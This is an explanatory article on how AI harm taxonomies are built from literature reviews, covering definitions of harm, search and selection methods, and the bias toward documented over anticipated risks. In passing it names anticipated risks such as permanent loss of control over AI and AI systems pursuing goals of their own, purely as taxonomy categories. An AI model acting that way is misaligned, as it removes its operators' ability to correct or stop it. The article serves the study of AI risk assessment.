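# Building AI Harm Taxonomies from Literature Reviews, and the Bias Toward Documented Harms

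## What a harm taxonomy is and how a literature review produces one

An AI harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of damage that artificial intelligence systems cause, or could cause, to people, groups, institutions or the environment. Typical entries include unfair discrimination, leaks of personal data, fraud, and the energy use of data centres. Companies, auditors, regulators and researchers use these lists to decide what to look for in a system, what to test and what to write rules about. By December 2025, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland keep up to date, contained 74 documents that classify AI risks in general.

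Harm taxonomies often come from literature reviews. Reviewers gather published studies, earlier frameworks and incident reports, mark the passages that describe a harm, and sort those passages into groups. One criticism of this method is that it favours harms that have already happened and been written up over risks from systems not yet deployed.

Harm here means damage to people, groups, institutions or the environment. Authors disagree on whether the word covers only damage that has already happened. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, and a risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. For example, a chatbot that invents legal precedents is a hazard. A lawyer who cites them and is reprimanded has suffered a harm, and a colleague deciding whether to use the same chatbot faces a risk.

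The reprimand is also an example of a documented harm, meaning one that a study, report or record describes as having happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found several such court filings among 499 publicly reported incidents. An anticipated risk is a harm that nobody has observed but that someone argues present or future systems could cause. A common example is permanent loss of control, in which people could never again direct, correct or stop an AI system. Research papers discuss both, so whether a literature review becomes a review of documented harms depends on the reviewers' choices.

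### Uses, and the cost of a missing category

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) presents a taxonomy for impact and risk assessments, intended mainly for practitioners with minimal knowledge of harms. Such a practitioner goes through the list and asks whether the product could cause each harm, and who would be affected. Slattery and colleagues recommend a similar process for design reviews, using the 24 subdomains of their taxonomy as a checklist. They add that a company can demonstrate due diligence by recording how it handles each subdomain that applies.

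An audit turns taxonomy entries into tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the authors' auditing firm Eticas, shows how this works for leaks of personal information. The entry lists three mechanisms: a model discloses data a user entered, it reproduces data memorised from its training text, or one customer's data reaches another customer. The paper grades disclosure using published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. Preset thresholds convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the highest severity determines the grade, which is E on a scale from A to E. The thresholds are a first attempt and the data come from a benchmark instead of a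 client's system, so the example demonstrates the procedure better than it supports the grade.

Eticas had no test yet for leaks between customers, so its entry for that risk has an empty slot where the test would go. An auditor who sees the slot knows that work remains. If a risk has no entry, nobody writes a test for it or is assigned to look for it, and the finished audit still looks complete. Practitioners who know little about harms are the least likely to notice that it is missing. Shelby and colleagues concede that any classification directs its users' attention to some issues over others.

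The same thing can happen in lawmaking. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), an announcement by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, researchers have mapped more than 1,000 AI governance documents onto taxonomies of risks, actors, sectors and other features. A legislator can use such a map to find listed risks that few laws address, but a risk missing from the taxonomy would not appear on the map, even if no law addressed it.

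### Systematic reviews, scoping reviews and meta-reviews

The kind of literature review behind a taxonomy affects what a reader may conclude from it. A systematic review answers a narrow question, such as whether a treatment works, by searching under a fixed protocol, judging how far each study can be trusted, and combining the results. A scoping review maps what a field has written on a broad question. *Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018) advises medical researchers to choose a scoping review to identify concepts or gaps, and a systematic review to gather evidence to guide practice. It warns that scoping reviews offer limited guidance for clinical or policy decisions because they generally don't assess studies for bias.

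Harm taxonomies fit poorly with that advice, since their makers map the literature and then give the map to practitioners as a tool. Practitioners cannot see from the map which categories rest on many experiments and which on one speculative paragraph. The lack of appraisal also bears on the charge of bias, because a scoping reviewer who does not grade evidence has no grounds for excluding an anticipated risk when the evidence for it is thin. If such risks are missing, they were lost through the definition of harm, the search, the selection of texts, or the grouping.

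Levac, Colquhoun and O'Brien (2010) raise a related objection in *Scoping studies*, that reviewers who use a scoping study to identify gaps in a literature may reach false conclusions about them if they don't assess the quality of the studies they find. For example, a topic can look well studied because there are twenty papers on it, even if all of them are weak.

A meta-review takes other reviews or taxonomies as its sources. Slattery and colleagues call their work a meta-review, and also a systematic review because they registered a protocol and searched by fixed rules. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and recorded each as its original authors had presented it. This method covers many risks with little effort, but the result depends on what earlier authors included, so it leaves out any risk that appears in none of the 74 documents.

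### The five stages of a scoping review

In 2005 Hilary Arksey and Lisa O'Malley published the framework that most scoping reviewers still follow. Shelby and colleagues used five of its stages: identifying the question, finding studies, selecting them, charting the data, and summarising.

A literature review starts with a question, which limits everything that follows. Shelby and colleagues asked how computing researchers conceptualise harms in algorithmic systems, with sub-questions on which harms earlier research describes, where researchers agree on types of harm, and what the gaps suggest for future work. These questions are about what researchers have written, so a correct answer can still omit a harm that no computing researcher has considered.

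The team searched a computing database by keyword, followed citations, and looked through the output of relevant organisations. They then applied an inclusion criterion, which is a rule for what enters a taxonomy, and kept texts that described or discussed both an algorithmic technology and its harms or adverse impacts. The resulting corpus, the set of sources a review includes, contained 172 articles and frameworks.

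An inclusion criterion can also apply to candidate categories. A documented-only rule admits a category only if there is evidence that the harm has occurred. Li and colleagues take a similar approach by covering only "existing" risks, those with observed real-world instances. Shelby and colleagues state no such rule for their sources, but they define harms as adverse lived experiences that result from a system's "deployment and operation in the world", which also favors harms that have already occurred.

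Charting means extracting the same items from every text. Two of the researchers independently read each source and entered its year, venue and definition or framing of harm into a spreadsheet. They also coded the texts, labelling passages by what they describe. They gave each new type of harm a new code and found more than one type in about 80% of the articles. The team stopped adding papers at saturation, the point at which further sources yield no new codes. Reviewers who keep reading the same kind of paper will reach saturation even if other kinds would have added new codes.

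In the last stage the team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the remainder. Where a group contained one dominant term, judged by how often authors cited it, they took that term as the name of the category. Five main themes came out:

- representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a community
- allocative harms, the unfair distribution of resources
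- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, which include harassment and other violence by means of technology
- societal harms

Arksey and O'Malley also described an optional sixth stage, consultation, in which stakeholders suggest further references and offer insights from outside the literature. Levac and colleagues argue that it should be compulsory. The five-stage version omits the only step meant to bring in unpublished information.

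### What else makers draw on

Li and colleagues list fourteen existing taxonomies and the method used to build each. Eight involve a literature review, and twelve draw on literature, AI incidents, or both. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some databases, nearly did. The list is not exhaustive, so these counts give only a rough idea of the field.

Two taxonomies on the list use neither source. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) is based on government and company policies, and *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) is based on expert workshops. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks, combines a literature review with a decision tree. A decision tree divides possible cases with a series of questions,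 so it can include a type of harm before anyone has seen an example.

Other taxonomies on the list rely more on documented sources. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) draws on a literature review, and *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (Lee, Yang et al., 2024) classifies privacy incidents. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024) combines several methods. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit et al., 2026) derives a machine-readable vocabulary from the EU AI Act and international standards.

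| Main source | Taxonomy | What the makers worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Research literature | Shelby and colleagues | 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic systems |
| Research literature | Weidinger and colleagues | Literature on generative AI |
| Earlier taxonomies | Slattery and colleagues | 74 documents (2026 edition) |
| Incidents | Lee and colleagues | 321 privacy incidents |
| Incidents | Li and colleagues | 499 generative AI incidents, with categories from earlier taxonomies as a start |
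| Laws and company policies | Zeng and colleagues | 8 government and 16 company policies |
| Laws and standards | Golpayegani and colleagues | EU AI Act and ISO/IEC standards |
| Audit practice | Galdon Clavell and colleagues | The firm's own audits, with mappings to 18 outside frameworks |
| Experts | Solaiman and colleagues | Workshops |
| Logical derivation | Critch and Russell | Decision tree, with a literature review |
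| Mixed | Abercrombie and colleagues | Use cases, literature, experts, 39 incident reports, community review |

These taxonomies are less independent than they look. Slattery and colleagues extended a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and others to build their list of domains. Li and colleagues started their harm codes from Weidinger and Abercrombie, took their privacy category from Lee, and added only one harm they had not seen in earlier literature, the flooding of places such as magazine submission queues with AI-generated material. Two taxonomies may agree because they share a source, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is complete.

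### Coverage and weight

The charge that taxonomies favour documented harms combines two claims. The first, about coverage, is that taxonomies leave out categories for anticipated risks. The second, about weight, is that even when taxonomies include these categories, few sources mention them and few entries fall under them, so a reader who skims the list will think they are minor.

Merging taxonomies can close gaps in coverage but leave the added harms with little weight. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed address 8 of the merged taxonomy's 24 subdomains on average, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 7% mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. An auditor who relies on a framework that omits these topics has a gap in coverage. The merged taxonomy gives each topic its own subdomain,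 but the entries are thin.

Anyone testing coverage also has to look at the subdomains. Over 75% of the documents touch on the domain that Slattery and colleagues call "AI system safety, failures & limitations", but that domain includes ordinary unreliability and opaque decision-making as well as AI systems that pursue goals of their own. A document counts if it mentions any of these, so the figure doesn't show how many documents cover anticipated risks.

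It is easier to check a taxonomy's coverage than the weight it gives each risk. To check coverage, a reviewer can take a list of candidate risks from an independent source and search the taxonomy for each one. Weight has no such test, because judging that a risk gets too little space requires a view of how much it should get. Slattery and colleagues report that 62% of the risks they coded arise after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages measure how often authors wrote about risks at each stage. Slattery and colleagues decline to call the split wrong, since the right one would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their database does not record.

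How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who uses the taxonomy as a checklist needs it to include every category and can ignore the counts, but someone who allocates effort by the counts treats the amount of attention authors give a harm as a proxy for its danger. Slattery and colleagues encourage something close to this when they suggest that regulators use technical standards to address the 42% of risks attributed to AI systems.

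Imbalances in the literature can also favour anticipated harms. According to its page in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the scoping review *Mapping the ethics of generative AI* examines such imbalances, including a disproportionate focus on risks, as well as unsubstantiated risk scenarios. If authors copy these scenarios from one another, a reviewer who counts mentions will give some anticipated risks more weight than the evidence supports.

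## Step one: defining harm, and what the definition already excludes

Reviewers have to define harm before they can search for accounts of it, and their definition then works as an inclusion criterion. If it covers only damage that has already happened, a reviewer has nothing to record from a detailed paper about a possible future harm. There is no standard definition. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, attributes some of the confusion between "risk" and "harm" to jurisdictions, industries and academic disciplines defining the words to suit their own needs.

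### Four ways to draw the line

Shelby and colleagues define harm as adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's "deployment and operation in the world". This requires evidence that a deployed system caused someone a bad experience, such as interviews with people whom a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding. Even a good argument about an unreleased model would not meet the definition.

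The definition ties harm to use on the view that harm comes from technical components and social power acting together, so the same software may hurt people in one setting and not in another. A reviewer who looked only at the software would miss part of the cause.

They did not apply the wording strictly, though. Their taxonomy includes damage from mining and from the labour behind AI products, much of which happens before deployment. It also illustrates economic loss with a quotation about what language models "may" do to artists' incomes. The taxonomy therefore covers some harms that occur before deployment and some that are merely expected, but only those that researchers had already described as harms.

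The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation, uses separate terms for actual and potential damage. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

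- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is the same except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. Near misses count as hazards. Classifying an event as an incident requires evidence of damage and of a causal path from the AI system to it, while a hazard requires only a credible account of how the damage could happen. Experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on the definitions, according to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI website. But Perset and Aranda give no probability at which an outcome becomes plausible, and they leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to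 cover.

The definition of an incident includes "development", so an incident can occur before a system is released. Perset and Aranda's example is a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. In that definition, "harm" means damage that has occurred, but in an annex it covers both actual and potential damage. A taxonomy builder who cites the OECD on harm should specify which sense they mean.

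Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, count potential damage as AI harm. They developed their framework at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after annotating about 100 incidents. In their framework, AI harm requires an affected entity, a "harm event" or "harm issue", and a direct link from that event or issue to what an AI system did. An entity can be a person, a company, a place or the natural environment. A harm event is one in which harm definitely occurred, while a harm issue is one in which it did not occur but there is "a reasonable probability that it could have occurred".

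The direct link is a demanding condition because the harm must not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. When a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. The condition on probability is less stable. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* describes an issue as potential harm that a system "might one day cause", and far more scenarios meet that standard than meet "reasonable probability".

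A fourth approach keeps actual and potential damage in one list and labels each entry. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, lists 21 risks. It marks a risk "observed" if it has already appeared, and "anticipated" if "further work is needed to indicate real-world manifestations". The conference paper that followed, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), bases the anticipated risks on assessments of other language technologies, so a risk can be included by analogy even if no language model has yet caused that harm.

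The 2021 report also excludes risks expected to depend on capabilities several years away, and risks that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "Anticipated" in its taxonomy therefore means anticipated soon, as of summer 2021, when the writing was finished.

### Two cases

Two cases show how much these approaches differ. Hoffmann and Frase recount the first, which is real. In 2018, journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority was using a risk prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments, and many fell into debt. The system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so it disproportionately accused immigrants.

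The second case is hypothetical. A developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can write working code for a cyberattack. Nobody outside the company has used the model.

| Approach | Benefits wrongly stopped | Attack capability found before release |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Harm (opportunity loss) | Outside the definition |
| Perset and Aranda | AI incident | AI hazard, if an incident could plausibly follow |
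| Hoffmann and Frase | Harm event | Harm issue, if harm is reasonably probable |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Observed risk, if the system uses a language model | Anticipated risk, on a strict reading |

The approaches would not all include the same versions of even the seemingly easy benefits case. If an official read the system's score and then stopped the payments, the word "indirectly" in the OECD's definition would cover it. CSET's test requires showing that the official would have decided differently without the score, which the agency's records may not reveal.

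Shelby and colleagues' category of opportunity loss fits the Dutch case. Their example is systems that "wrongfully deny welfare benefits" and other resources to people of colour. But they place opportunity loss under allocative harms, which they define as withholding resources from historically marginalised groups. A family that loses its benefits through a random data error, with no pattern by race or class, has had an adverse lived experience but has no obvious place among the allocative harms. Category definitions can therefore exclude documented harms too.

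The attack capability meets neither part of Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm, since nobody has deployed the model and nobody has suffered. If a criminal later used it to disable a hospital's computers, the patients' injuries would fit the taxonomy's subcategory "diminished health and well-being". But the taxonomy has no entry that would prompt a developer to test for the capability beforehand.

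Hoffmann and Frase count problems that developers find in testing as harm issues. Their example is "snow-blindness", the tendency of self-driving cars to detect lanes and obstacles poorly in bad weather. Harm is fairly easy to judge as reasonably probable in that case, because semi-autonomous cars already drive in snow. An attack capability, by contrast, does damage only if someone gains access to the model and misuses it, and that depends on safeguards the developer may still be choosing. A developer confident in its safeguards could argue that there is no harm issue, though that argument is harder to sustain under the OECD's "could plausibly" wording.

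Weidinger and colleagues have an entry for models that help write code for cyberattacks or weapons. A strict reader would mark this case "anticipated", because a laboratory result is not a real-world manifestation. But some of the evidence behind their "observed" marks also comes from tests. For unfair discrimination, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. One defence of treating the two cases differently is that a demeaning sentence is already part of the harm, while attack code on a test machine has hurt nobody.

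### Observed and anticipated as labels

Unlike exclusion, labelling lets readers filter for documented harms while keeping the rest visible to those planning tests for a new model. But a single label per entry can hide large differences in the evidence.

Weidinger and colleagues mark their entire entry on unfair discrimination "observed". The evidence that language models produce stereotypes is direct. But the claim that a recruitment tool built on a language model may pass over disadvantaged groups is based on experience with other kinds of machine learning, such as a hiring model that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". That claim was a well-founded forecast about language models, but the label doesn't distinguish it from the directly observed harm.

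Labels also work better for some kinds of harm than others. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as bias or the spread of misinformation. When they adapted their framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, they stopped separating events from issues for intangible harm because the two were hard to tell apart and the reports often lacked the necessary detail. Coders who label intangible harms will probably disagree.

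A more useful label would record what someone observed, in which system, and when. "Biased output in a 2021 test" and "applicants rejected by a hiring tool in use" would then be separate records in the same category. The date matters because an anticipated risk may have since become an actual harm, so the taxonomy's builder has to check later incidents.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Category names can also mislead readers about what a taxonomy covers. Shelby and colleagues have a subcategory called "loss of agency or control", which a reader could easily mistake for loss of control over AI systems. The subcategory covers cases in which an algorithm, or someone's abuse of one, reduces a person's autonomy.

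One example of lost autonomy is profiling, in which a system sorts people in ways that restrict their access to basic services and gives them too little opportunity to contest the result. Another is a curated feed that draws a user towards white supremacy or disordered eating. Creators also lose autonomy when they change their posts for fear that a platform will hide them. In a milder example from the paper's table, a photo app showed someone a picture of their dead mother, and the person was distracted for the rest of the working day.

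In these cases a person loses some control over their own life, but the company or agency that runs the system can still change it or switch it off. In the AI safety sense of the term, the operator can no longer do either. Searching the paper for "control" also brings up "coercive control", a pattern of domestic abuse that can include accessing a partner's accounts. None of these passages is about a system that its operator cannot stop.

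The confusion matters most to someone who compares or merges taxonomies by their labels. An auditor could mark loss of control over AI as covered when it is missing. A meta-reviewer could file a paper on uncontrollable AI under personal autonomy, where readers looking for it would miss it. Recording who loses control, and over what, prevents both mistakes.

The four approaches treat permanent loss of control over AI differently. Shelby and colleagues' definition excludes it until it happens. Weidinger and colleagues' time limit excludes the versions that depend on distant capabilities or superintelligence. Perset and Aranda's definition of a hazard includes any version that someone can make plausible. Hoffmann and Frase's framework requires a reasonable probability, so a reviewer using it would have to judge how likely such an event is before deciding whether to include it.

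### Choosing harm, hazard or risk as the unit

A builder has to decide what each entry in the taxonomy stands for, and the choice affects every later step.

If the unit is a harm, the categories name kinds of damage, such as debt or injury. Reviewers look for texts that report damage, then code who suffered it and how. Tangible harms are the easiest to code consistently. Hoffmann and Frase's annotators agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some might call this an inconvenience, while others might say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress. The main drawback of this unit is that it covers new technology poorly. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that there may be little empirical research on harm to consult when a type of system is new,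 and give code generation and text-to-image models as examples.

If the unit is a hazard, the categories name conditions that could lead to damage, such as a capability, a flaw in training or an unsuitable setting. Reviewers can then use test results and near misses without waiting for someone to be harmed. They do need a threshold for plausibility, because almost any flaw could cause harm by some route. They also have to keep hazards and harms in separate columns. Otherwise they would count the chatbot's invented precedents and the lawyer's reprimand as two entries, though both belong to one chain of events.

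If a taxonomy's entries are risks, each one needs a likelihood and a severity. Scoping reviews rarely supply these estimates, and many taxonomies use "risk" loosely for any possible harm. Weidinger and colleagues, for instance, label whether a risk has appeared but not how likely or serious it is. A builder who wants risks in the full sense has to add columns for likelihood and severity when charting the sources, then look elsewhere for the many estimates missing from the literature.

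A taxonomy meant to guide testing before release is better organized by hazard, as long as each entry also records the damage the hazard could cause and whether anyone has observed that damage. Readers can then filter the list for documented harms, whereas a builder who started with only documented harms would need a new search to find the rest.

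## Step two: searching for and selecting the literature

After defining harm, reviewers choose search terms, databases and an end date, then apply rules that exclude most of what they find. You can seldom tell from a finished taxonomy which texts were left out, but for three taxonomies the search is described in enough detail to show where the losses occur.

### Eight phrases in a computing index

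*Sociotechnical Harms*, the 2022 preprint of a 2023 taxonomy paper by Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, describes a literature search that ran from February to July 2022. They started with the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, an index that the Association for Computing Machinery maintains, and searched full texts and metadata for eight phrases. These were "AI harm", "ML harm" (for machine learning), "algorithmic harm", "data harm", "sociotechnical harm", "harm(s) taxonomy", and two terms from fairness research, "allocative harm" and "representational harm".

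All eight search phrases contain the word "harm". A paper on how a language model could help someone plan a cyberattack would match only if it contained one of these phrases, and authors on that subject often write about risks, threats or misuse instead.

Shelby and colleagues report strong agreement in the literature about what allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms are, and they conclude that research on the first two is deeper than research on other harms. They searched for those two by name, which may account for some of that depth. The search can't explain the whole pattern, because they did not search for quality-of-service harm by name.

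The index returned 118 papers, or 85 after duplicates were removed. The team found another 125 by following citations and searching the output of particular organisations. They then excluded 38 texts that failed the inclusion criteria or had no full text available, which left 172. They did not report how many were excluded for each reason. At most 85 of the 172 came from the index, so at least 87, just over half, came from the other searches.

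Those routes have their own biases. Following citations leads to work that computing researchers already cite, which here included much-cited research from sociology and from science and technology studies. The team also relied on its own knowledge and networks, which led it to organisations such as the US standards agency NIST, the research institute Data & Society and the Aspen Institute, a think tank. Reviewers with contacts in biosecurity or defence would have found different organisations.

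The preprint also reports the sixth stage, consultation, which the 2023 version leaves out. Shelby and colleagues consulted product managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers, and AI ethicists and social scientists. These people suggested references and clearer wording, and tried the taxonomy on existing or imagined projects. The preprint mentions no new category that came from them.

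### 17,288 records and a ranking program

Slattery and colleagues wanted documents that classify AI risks, so they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for at least one term from each of three groups:

- AI or artificial intelligence, AGI or artificial general intelligence
- framework, review, or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- risk, harm or hazard

On 4 April 2024 they ran this search in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and on seven preprint servers. They kept only documents in English.

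Including "hazard" and "artificial general intelligence" makes the search more open to anticipated risks than using "harm" alone, though the AGI terms add less than they seem to. Any abstract containing "AI" already satisfies the first group, so the AGI terms bring in only abstracts that use neither of the usual names for AI. The second group excludes far more papers. For example, it would miss a detailed argument that AI could cause a particular catastrophe if the abstract called the paper an analysis or a scenario.

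The search and the later consultations produced 17,288 unique records, too many for two people to read quickly. They used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant at the top of the list. After labelling 264 randomly chosen records to train it, the reviewers worked down the list and planned to stop when they had met four conditions:

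- They had found all four papers that they had named in advance as essential.
- They had screened at least twice the number of records they expected to be relevant.
- They had screened more than 10% of the total.
- The last 50 records had contained nothing relevant.

These rules are meant to find 95% of the relevant records. The reviewers met the last three conditions but not the first, because one essential paper had not appeared. The program had ranked it several thousand places further down, which they attribute to a bug. When they switched to a different ranking model, the paper came up within the first two records. They then rechecked the records they had rejected for mistakes.

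By the end, the reviewers had screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 (54%) unscreened. The essential-papers test revealed a serious fault, but it works only for papers that reviewers already know about. If the program had buried an unfamiliar paper in the same way, they would have had no warning.

Reading a small random sample of the remainder would help only a little, because relevant records are so rare. If reviewers read 300 of the 9,343 at random and found nothing, up to about 90 relevant documents could still be among the rest, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to read roughly 2,400, also finding nothing, to bring that figure down to ten. The true number is probably much lower, since the program had ranked these records as unlikely to be relevant, but a small sample could not confirm it.

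The team read 91 documents in full and included 43. The database search returned a large number of records but supplied only 21 of the 43, while 13 came from citations and nine from experts. The 22 documents from citations and experts may have been missing from the databases, failed to match the search terms, or ranked too low. The published counts don't show how many documents each explanation accounts for.

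### Documents that the rules excluded

Slattery and colleagues excluded theses, book chapters, commentaries and editorials after pilot searches suggested they would add a lot of screening but few relevant documents. They also excluded frameworks for a single industry or location. This second rule mostly leaves out documented harms, such as those in a taxonomy of hospital software failures.

The team added two further exclusions after registering its protocol, the plan that reviewers publish before they start. One removed documents about a single category of risk, and the other removed documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. The reviewers wanted to keep only the most relevant documents, which makes sense for a catalogue of broad frameworks. But the first exclusion also rules out careful studies of a single subject, such as how AI could help someone make a biological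 weapon, or unfair lending. Both subjects can still enter through a general framework, usually in less detail.

After the original search, the collection grew through recommendations. The team emailed authors whose documents were newly included, put a form on its website and asked experts it met at events. Between May 2024 and March 2025, people suggested 44 documents, of which 22 were eligible, bringing the total to 65. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) lists nine more, for a total of 74.

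Recommendations can bring in new subjects quickly. The team found the paper that deals most directly with risks from interacting AI systems this way. However, researchers whose frameworks are already included are likely to recommend work they know, so a group that none of them reads may be left out no matter how many rounds of emails the team sends.

### Searching for catastrophe by name

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), whose lead author also co-authored the MIT repository, looked instead for large-scale threats to societies or economies. It took its definition of systemic risk from the EU AI Act, which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so a risk did not need to have caused damage already.

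They drafted two sets of search terms. The first matched records containing words such as "catastrophic" and "risk" anywhere in the record, and the second matched only records containing phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "existential risk", "extinction risk" or "societal harm". In May 2024 three reviewers tested both sets in Web of Science, Scopus and the legal database MyHein. They judged up to 200 of the newest results per database by title, found 13.4% relevant with the first set and 24.8% with the second, and chose the second.

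That test measures how much irrelevant material reviewers must read. It gives little evidence of how many relevant papers each version would find in total, because the reviewers judged at most 200 results from any one list. The loose version could have returned more relevant papers further down its list. It would also find an abstract about "risks that could prove catastrophic", which the phrases miss.

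The final search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three people independently screened every title and abstract, without using a program to rank them, and kept 112. A closer check reduced these to 86. The resulting taxonomy has 13 categories, including one for loss of control and misaligned AI and another for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

So a literature review can cover anticipated risks well if its authors look for them. That biases the review toward those risks, since anyone who searches for "existential risk" will find papers about it. The presence of a control category is not evidence of how likely loss of control is, and Uuk and colleagues state that they did not evaluate how plausible any risk was. They also warn that they may have left out useful keywords, that some of their sources were not peer-reviewed, and that the literature may not yet cover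 risks from newer technology.

| | Shelby and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search date | February to July 2022 | 4 April 2024 | Test in May 2024 |
| Main databases | ACM Guide | Scopus, seven preprint servers | Web of Science, Scopus, MyHein |
| Words for damage | "Harm", in fixed phrases | Risk, harm, hazard | Phrases for large-scale risk or harm |
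| Initial results | 118 | 17,288 | 1,781 |
| Texts included | 172, with citation and organisation searches | 43, later 74 | 86 |
| Notable exclusions | Texts with no full text available | Single-risk and single-sector documents | Websites, newspapers, blogs |

### Words, disciplines and languages

The search terms for the technology matter as much as the terms for harm. Slattery and colleagues did not search for "machine learning", "algorithm" or "language model". Uuk and colleagues required "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose AI", so an abstract that used only "AI" would not match. Both searches could miss a paper about "foundation models", a common name for large general-purpose systems, even if it was entirely about risk.

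Disciplines also study harm in different ways. Shelby and colleagues observed that machine learning papers often mention a harm to motivate technical work without studying it, while research on human-computer interaction often examines one type of harm in depth. A search of a computing index will return both kinds of paper. Uuk and colleagues extended their search further into law with MyHein, but none of the three teams used a database specifically for security studies, where a reviewer might expect work on military or terrorist uses of AI.

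Nearly everything the teams included was in English. Slattery and colleagues attributed this to the cost of finding and translating other documents. Nine of their 65 documents from March 2025 had corresponding authors in China, so the restriction excludes work in other languages but not researchers from other countries. Coverage of national rules and local reports of harm is probably the most affected. Shelby and colleagues describe their literature as mainly Eurocentric, with few perspectives from most of the world, and say that this affects which experiences readers can recognise as harm.

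### What reviewers discard, and what nobody publishes

Reviews limited to academic publications often miss the first accounts of an actual harm. Someone wrongly refused a loan may go to a newspaper or an advocacy group years before a researcher writes about the case. Uuk and colleagues excluded newspapers, magazines and websites because they were interested in academic usage and did not find these sources useful for their question. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on scholarship leaves out community advocacy, and that some kinds of harm may have no name in scholarship. They add that conference themes, funding and institutional priorities influence what computing researchers study.

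Slattery and colleagues accepted reports from outside universities, but 35 of their 65 documents had a corresponding author at a university. Fifteen came from industry, and the other 15 from governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations. They point out that most of their documents did not define risk or review earlier research systematically, which makes inherited gaps more likely.

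A literature search will miss analyses that companies and governments keep private. An AI company may work out in detail how a criminal could misuse its model, and a government may work out how a hostile state could. Publishing these analyses could help an attacker, expose product plans or break secrecy rules. They mostly concern events their authors hope to prevent, so their absence probably affects the coverage of anticipated risks more than that of documented harms.

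Organisations' published documents are an imperfect substitute for their unpublished analyses. Slattery and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 and Google DeepMind's 2024 risk-management frameworks as examples that cover only a narrow set of risks. Their later additions include a broader document, a UK government discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, but readers cannot know what the government left out. A reviewer could ask companies and agencies for only the headings of their unpublished analyses, because a heading is usually enough to show that a category is missing from the taxonomy.

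### How old the evidence is when the taxonomy appears

A documented harm takes a long time to reach a taxonomy. A company has to release a system, someone has to be harmed, and a researcher has to study the harm and publish. Reviewers then have to find the study, code it and publish their taxonomy. The harm takes longer still to reach a meta-review, because another taxonomy has to include it first.

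| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues finish writing their report on language model risks |
| July 2022 | Shelby and colleagues finish their search |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | Shelby and colleagues publish their conference paper |
| April 2024 | Slattery and colleagues search the databases |
| August 2024 | They release the first version of the repository |
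| March 2026 | Slattery and colleagues publish the journal version |

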